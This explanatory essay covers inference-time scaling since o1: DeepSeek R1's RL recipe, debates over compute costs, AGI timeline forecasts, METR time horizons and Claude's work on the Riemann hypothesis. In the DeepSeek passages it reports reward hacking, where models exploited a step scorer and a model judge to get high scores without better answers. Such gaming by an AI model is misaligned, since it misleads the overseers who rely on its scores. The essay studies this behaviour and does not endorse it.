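Brown had been making the case for inference-time compute since his work on poker. In 2015 his group's poker program lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands. He then found that letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. "I literally thought it was a bug," he told a conference that VentureBeat covered. A successor, Libratus, beat top players in 2017. In a 2023 podcast with the AI company Imbue, while he was still at Meta's research lab, he pointed out that companies were scaling up the training of language models while "the inference cost is still fixed". But the search methods in game programs suited particular games, and the one that worked for Go didn't work for poker. A chain of thought is more general because it can be about anything people can put into words.

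Two papers from the summer of 2024 tested the idea on language models. In July, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same problems (*Large Language Monkeys*, 2024). One open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in a single attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Automatic tests showed which attempts had worked. Without such a check, most of the benefit disappeared. On maths problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share answered correctly using the usual ways of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

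*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024) compared a small model given extra inference-time compute with a model about 14 times larger, using the same total compute for each. The small model could win on problems that it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and using the compute for pre-training worked better. So a month before the launch, there was already good evidence that inference could replace some pre-training, but not all of it. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reported that a 1-billion-parameter model could beat a 405-billion-parameter one on a maths test, though the best method varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

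### How OpenAI trained o1

OpenAI disclosed little about how its RL worked. By late 2024, outside researchers had four main guesses about the details:

1. Filtering correct attempts. OpenAI trains the model on its own successful attempts, much as in STaR, the Stanford method from the July leak.
2. Rewarding steps. A second model scores each step of the reasoning, so that good work earns a reward before the answer arrives.
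3. Guided search. The model explores a tree of possible continuations, much as AlphaGo explored moves in Go, and a scorer steers it towards promising branches. Training then teaches the model to reason that way without the tree.
4. Learning to correct. OpenAI builds chains of thought that contain a mistake, then something like "wait, that's wrong", then a correct solution, and trains the model on them.

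The o1 team's account was evidence against the last guess. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the researchers had long discussed how to get a model to notice its mistakes and backtrack. When they let the model think for longer, as a baseline, it began to do both "almost emergently".

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as o1 on AIME, and described how it was trained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had first trained a version called R1-Zero. It took a pre-trained model, showed it no examples of good reasoning, and told it to write out its reasoning and then an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Simple rules scored each attempt on whether it followed the format and whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, but not on the reasoning itself.

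DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the rest of its group. If r is the attempt's reward, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already solve occasionally.

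Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, and it started writing "wait" and rechecking its work, though DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit. DeepSeek did contribute to the growth in length by doubling the maximum length partway through training, when both length and accuracy jumped.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and using guided search, but abandoned both. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and models learned to exploit the scorer. Guided search faced far more possible continuations than there are in chess, and the scorer it relied on was hard to train.

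DeepSeek showed with R1 that a company could match o1 without step rewards or search. That doesn't establish how OpenAI built o1, since OpenAI may have got methods to work that DeepSeek could not. DeepSeek also used filtering, training R1 on a selection of a model's own attempts between two rounds of RL. R1-Zero didn't learn to reason from nothing, because its pre-training data was rich in maths and code. DeepSeek acknowledged that this data also included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models.

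The recipe also did not cover tasks where no rule can check the answer, such as most writing. For these, DeepSeek used a model to judge R1's answers, but only for the last 400 steps of training, because longer training with the judge taught R1 to get high scores without giving better answers.

### The cost of a straight line

OpenAI's charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line means that steady gains in score require exponential growth in compute. In more familiar charts, such as those for Moore's law, the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a straight line means exponential growth in what the technology can do. Ord made this point in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points, every ten extra points require about 2.2 times as much compute.

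Exponential growth in compute is also typical of brute force. *Large Language Monkeys* reported curves much like OpenAI's from only repeating the same attempt. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the charts couldn't show it. He would have been more impressed by a steeper line or a higher ceiling than earlier models had.

His main example was the December 2024 preview of o3. ARC Prize ran the model on 400 of its puzzles for $6,677, about $17 each, and it scored 82.8%. A second run used 172 times as much compute and scored 91.5%, according to Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. The gain is about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, although the S-curve would be flattening at scores that high.

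Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the larger run had cost. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,400 per puzzle. In spring 2025 it raised the estimate to as much as $30,000, Sherwood News reported, after deciding that o1-pro, then the most expensive model on the market, was a better guide to the price. By December 2025, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* was using the lower price of o3-pro, which brought the estimate back down. The estimates changed because ARC Prize assumed different prices for the same amount of compute. Even the lowest was far above the $3 or so that Ord said an untrained person would charge.

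Ord later argued that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference takes about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, because the line in the training chart is half as steep. A chart of o3's training fitted this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Scaling RL had looked cheap because companies started with so little of it. When RL makes up 1% of the training bill, a tenfold increase adds less than a tenth to the total. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

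If RL becomes too expensive to scale, companies will have to rely on longer thinking, which already accounted for most of the gains. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model with what was probably its base model. On the hardest MATH problems, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher with answers of the same length, and gained another 28 points from chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Across three tests, longer chains produced 63% to 92% of the improvement.

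The research group Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argued that the cost of any given ability falls quickly, very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. The Decoder reported a larger drop on ARC's puzzles, where o4-mini matched o1-pro's accuracy for about five cents a task instead of eleven dollars. Epoch AI acknowledged that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones.

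Epoch AI also thought the evidence behind the 10,000-fold figure was thin. Ord had estimated slopes from a few points, mostly from one company's charts, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used.

Ord is right that each further improvement costs exponentially more, and Epoch AI is right that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. A five- to tenfold fall in cost each year would add 20 to 30 points at a fixed budget on a test that behaved like AIME. That makes last year's best results affordable, but getting the next improvement first is still exponentially more expensive. Ord's claim that RL scales worse than inference is well supported for OpenAI's early reasoning models, but the exact ratio is an estimate too rough to base a forecast on.

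### When more thinking helps

Brown's rule of thumb is that thinking helps when an answer is easier to check than to find. His example is a sudoku, which anyone can check once it is complete. Thinking longer won't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they don't know it.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), who released 1.4 million attempts by open models, point out that extra compute does little when problems are too easy or so hard that the model almost never reaches a solution. They also warn against treating all inference-time compute as the same. A single chain can get stuck on an early misconception, a scorer choosing among many attempts has more chances to pick a wrong answer that looks right, and a guided search may discard the only path to the solution.

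More thinking sometimes makes an answer worse. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of the chain of thought and then falls, and wrong answers tend to come with longer chains. That alone doesn't prove that longer chains cause the errors, because hard problems lead to both. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) offers better evidence because its experiments tracked when answers flipped as the token budget grew. Extra tokens helped less and less, and models sometimes abandoned correct answers. One model kept benefiting for longer than another of the same size, so training makes a difference.

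Much overthinking only wastes money. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning chains that continue after a correct answer from those that lead the model to abandon it, and making models more concise doesn't necessarily fix the second problem. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reports that overthinking is especially common on trivial or unsolvable questions. When a problem lacks a necessary premise, a reasoning model may repeatedly question its own reasoning instead of pointing out that something is missing.

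In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) explain theoretically how models learn from example chains of thought. Such a model may have to reason for longer than any example it saw in training, and its small errors can then accumulate or amplify one another. If the examples are short, adding more of them can make long reasoning worse before making it stable.

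These results mostly concern single chains of thought. A single chain eventually becomes too slow because the model has to write its steps one after another. Brown expects the largest efforts to divide the work among many AI agents that specialise and share what they learn.

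## What o1 did to AGI timelines

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, usually called timelines, hardly moved when o1 came out. They moved a little three months later, when OpenAI showed its results for o3. The people who expected AGI soonest had already assumed that something like o1 was coming.

In mid-2024, GPT-5 had still not been released, and many people thought language models were levelling off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published that June. "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible," he wrote in a chapter preserved on Longterm Wiki.

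He forecast progress by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding another half. That came to roughly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, which he thought would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model make better use of the abilities it already has.

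One such change was longer thinking. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. The models of the time could use a few hundred tokens coherently, or a few minutes of human thought. Hundreds of thousands of tokens would equal a working week, and millions several months. Going from hundreds to millions takes four orders of magnitude more inference-time compute. He guessed from programs that play board games that this might be equivalent to three orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

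o1 supported this part of his case within three months. The 25,000 tokens of reasoning that OpenAI suggested allowing for equal about four hours of thought on Aschenbrenner's scale and cover two of his four orders of magnitude. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scorecard of his predictions, judges his framework "unusually well calibrated". But o1 didn't show that the remaining two orders of magnitude would lead to AGI.

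### The forecasts

| Forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "Strong AGI" | 2031 to 2033, since March 2023 | Mid-2031, after o3 | About a year earlier |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | 2030 | 2029, after o3 | About a year earlier |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, median for AGI | 2027, in June 2024 | 2028, in April 2025 | A year later |
| Sam Altman, superintelligence | No date | "A few thousand days", on 23 September 2024 | Unknown |

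Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, and Manifold is a prediction market that runs mostly on play money. The numbers for both come from *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a LessWrong post from January 2025. The post dates the Metaculus drop to o3, not o1. Both forecasts had already been fluctuating, so that drop may also be noise. The post suggests that forecasters had already allowed for longer reasoning, because neither chain of thought nor reinforcement learning was new.

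Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. By then his own median was 2028, and that November he put it at around 2030. Someone who already expected AGI within three years would have expected a breakthrough like o1 at about that time, so its arrival gave him little reason to choose an earlier date.

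Eleven days after the launch, Altman wrote in an essay called *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. The prediction was broad, since two thousand days from then is March 2030 and five thousand is June 2038. He credited deep learning in general, which had kept improving with scale, rather than o1.

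Enthusiasts revised their estimates much more. On launch day, the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson raised what he calls his conservative countdown to AGI from 76% to 81%. Nobody knows how far away AGI is, so the figure mostly reflects how impressed he was.

On 6 December 2024, the day after the full o1 came out, Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI. He meant a model that was better than most humans at most tasks, not one that beat every human at every task. Even that claim was hard to reconcile with o1-preview's poor performance as an agent in METR's tests.

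In early January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Two weeks later he wrote that the company had not built it and would not release it the next month, and asked his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. The two statements don't contradict each other, but the first helps explain the excitement he was trying to calm.

### Arguments for and against shorter timelines

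The simplest argument for shorter AGI timelines was that o1 had opened a new source of improvement just as pre-training looked harder to scale. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on the January post, thought OpenAI had built o1 largely to produce training data for the next model, and that this was more important.

If o1 finds the right answer after many false starts, OpenAI can delete the dead ends and train a successor on the clean solution. The successor then solves similar problems quickly and can use its thinking time on harder ones, and OpenAI can train the next model on those solutions. DeepMind's Go programs had improved in a similar way. Gwern saw little value in long inference without this loop. He compared it to a stimulant because it raises a score immediately but then stops helping, as the search soon needs a smarter model to direct it.

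He also pointed out a weakness in his own argument. If the skill didn't transfer to very different tasks, o1's training might produce a single jump in benchmark scores, after which progress would return to its old pace.

There were two reasons to move AGI forecasts later or leave them unchanged. Ord showed that each further gain from longer thinking takes exponentially more computation. The gains were also largest where a computer can check the answer. No rule can score a business strategy or a new research direction, and much of the intellectual work AGI would have to do is like this.

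How much this second fact matters depends on whether a computer can check most AI research. If it can, models trained on checkable problems could speed up the development of their successors, including successors with better judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this argument in November 2026, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expected the methods behind that proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he thought included making better AI.

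METR tested part of this claim the same month. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a normal piece of research work, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the gains in maths and code had not brought all the judgement that AI research requires. Models could still speed up research a lot, since a researcher with good judgement can hand everything else to them.

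### Fewer copies of a strong model

Expensive inference would also reduce the number of copies of the first AGI that could be run. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, had warned that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The January post estimated that models like o3 might cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had assumed, in which case those computers could run only several hundred thousand copies.

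That would still be far more researchers than any AI company employs, and the reprieve would be short. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, which would erase a factor of 1,000 in three to four and a half years.

Until then, expensive inference favours whoever owns the most chips. A terrorist group that stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, could not afford to run it at full strength, though a rich state could. But according to the post, a reasoning model can be smaller than an ordinary model of equal ability. This would weaken one proposed defence against theft, which is to limit how much data can leave a data centre, because a smaller file is easier to smuggle out.

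Rules based on training compute become less reliable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can keep a model below that threshold and make it more capable by giving it more compute at inference. American export controls on chips have a similar problem, because the best chips for inference may not be the best ones for training.

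A company may also decide not to sell its strongest model. Gwern asked why anyone would use scarce compute to serve customers rather than to train a successor. If companies reason this way, a law that applies when a model is released will not cover the most capable models.

Brown saw the expense as a chance to get early warning of new abilities. In his slides for Stanford CS224R, he wrote that an ability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Testers with a large budget could therefore see what everyone would soon have, and governments could prepare. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, that 10,000-fold fall in cost would take four to six years. If Epoch AI is right, the warning would come earlier than Brown suggested.

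### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known measurements of how AI has progressed since o1. It asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

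The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks close to a model's horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
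|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Roughly 20 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

METR first published the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model of November 2026 manages tasks of about 40 hours, 120 times as long as o1-preview managed. At the earlier pace, it would manage a little over four hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

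The speed-up was not obvious at first. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been reasonable arguments that much more RL would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached barely a quarter of that. He found that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

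Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March she thought this guess was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She did not take the new figure for Opus 4.6 literally, however, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because METR had too few long tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November, so the latest figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

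*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Ord's argument about the cost of RL also suggests a slowdown. METR's November results showed no sign of one, though the prediction also covers 2027.

It is harder to say how much of the acceleration is due to o1's method. The timing fits, since horizons began to grow faster in 2024 and companies have scaled up RL ever since. But o1-preview was only slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, and METR's curve can't separate the effect of longer thinking from the effects of better pre-training or better agent software.

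METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from different definitions of a task. But Epoch AI also tried six models on its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

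METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gave more direct evidence about timelines. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

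In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and that many people had shortened their timelines in response. His own naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The LessWrong post on time horizons had given a median of three years to AGI, or about 2029. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt the earliest of these dates. If METR is right that research speed has doubled, that is a better reason to take AGI this decade seriously than anything OpenAI published in September 2024.

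### The Riemann hypothesis

On launch day Brown posted a thread asking what people would pay for a new cancer drug, better batteries or "a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". *o1* (2024), a page on Thompson's website, reproduces the thread. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some trivial exceptions. If true, it would tightly limit how the prime numbers are distributed.

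Anthropic set Claude to work on it in August 2026. Claude didn't succeed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and directed 60 other copies of itself, while the humans did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that none of these approaches could lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

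On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a more general version. In his statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the strategy, combining two ideas from a much simpler setting and finding the right place to apply them. After that, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November.

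The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Alpöge released no version for human readers because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers from the Lean community certified the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he compiled every file himself and ran the proof through two independent checkers without an error.

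The price Brown asked about is still unknown. Alpöge used internal Claude models, according to Binder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, and did not disclose how much compute they needed. The length of the proof gives a rough minimum. Assuming ten tokens a line, the Lean code alone comes to about 170 million tokens, nearly 7,000 times the reasoning allowance OpenAI suggested for o1-preview. Generating that many tokens once at o1-preview's launch price would cost about $10,000, not counting any failed attempts.

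*You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog Grey Enlightenment, guesses that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computation as the blogger, who had spent $1,300 on a much smaller result. At the blogger's prices, that would be more than $1 million, the sum Brown had imagined people paying for an answer to a very hard problem, but the figure rests on a guess and on the price of a consumer subscription.

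Brown had pictured a model that thinks about one question for days or weeks, but what happened was closer to a long collaboration. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that described months of repeated work guided by an expert. The work clearly took a great deal of inference, but nobody has published how long any single run lasted, or how far Claude would have got without Alpöge's strategy.

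The announcement surprised forecasters. Just before it, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was around 2035, and in July it had still been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their predictions regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but he doubts they were close to 2026.
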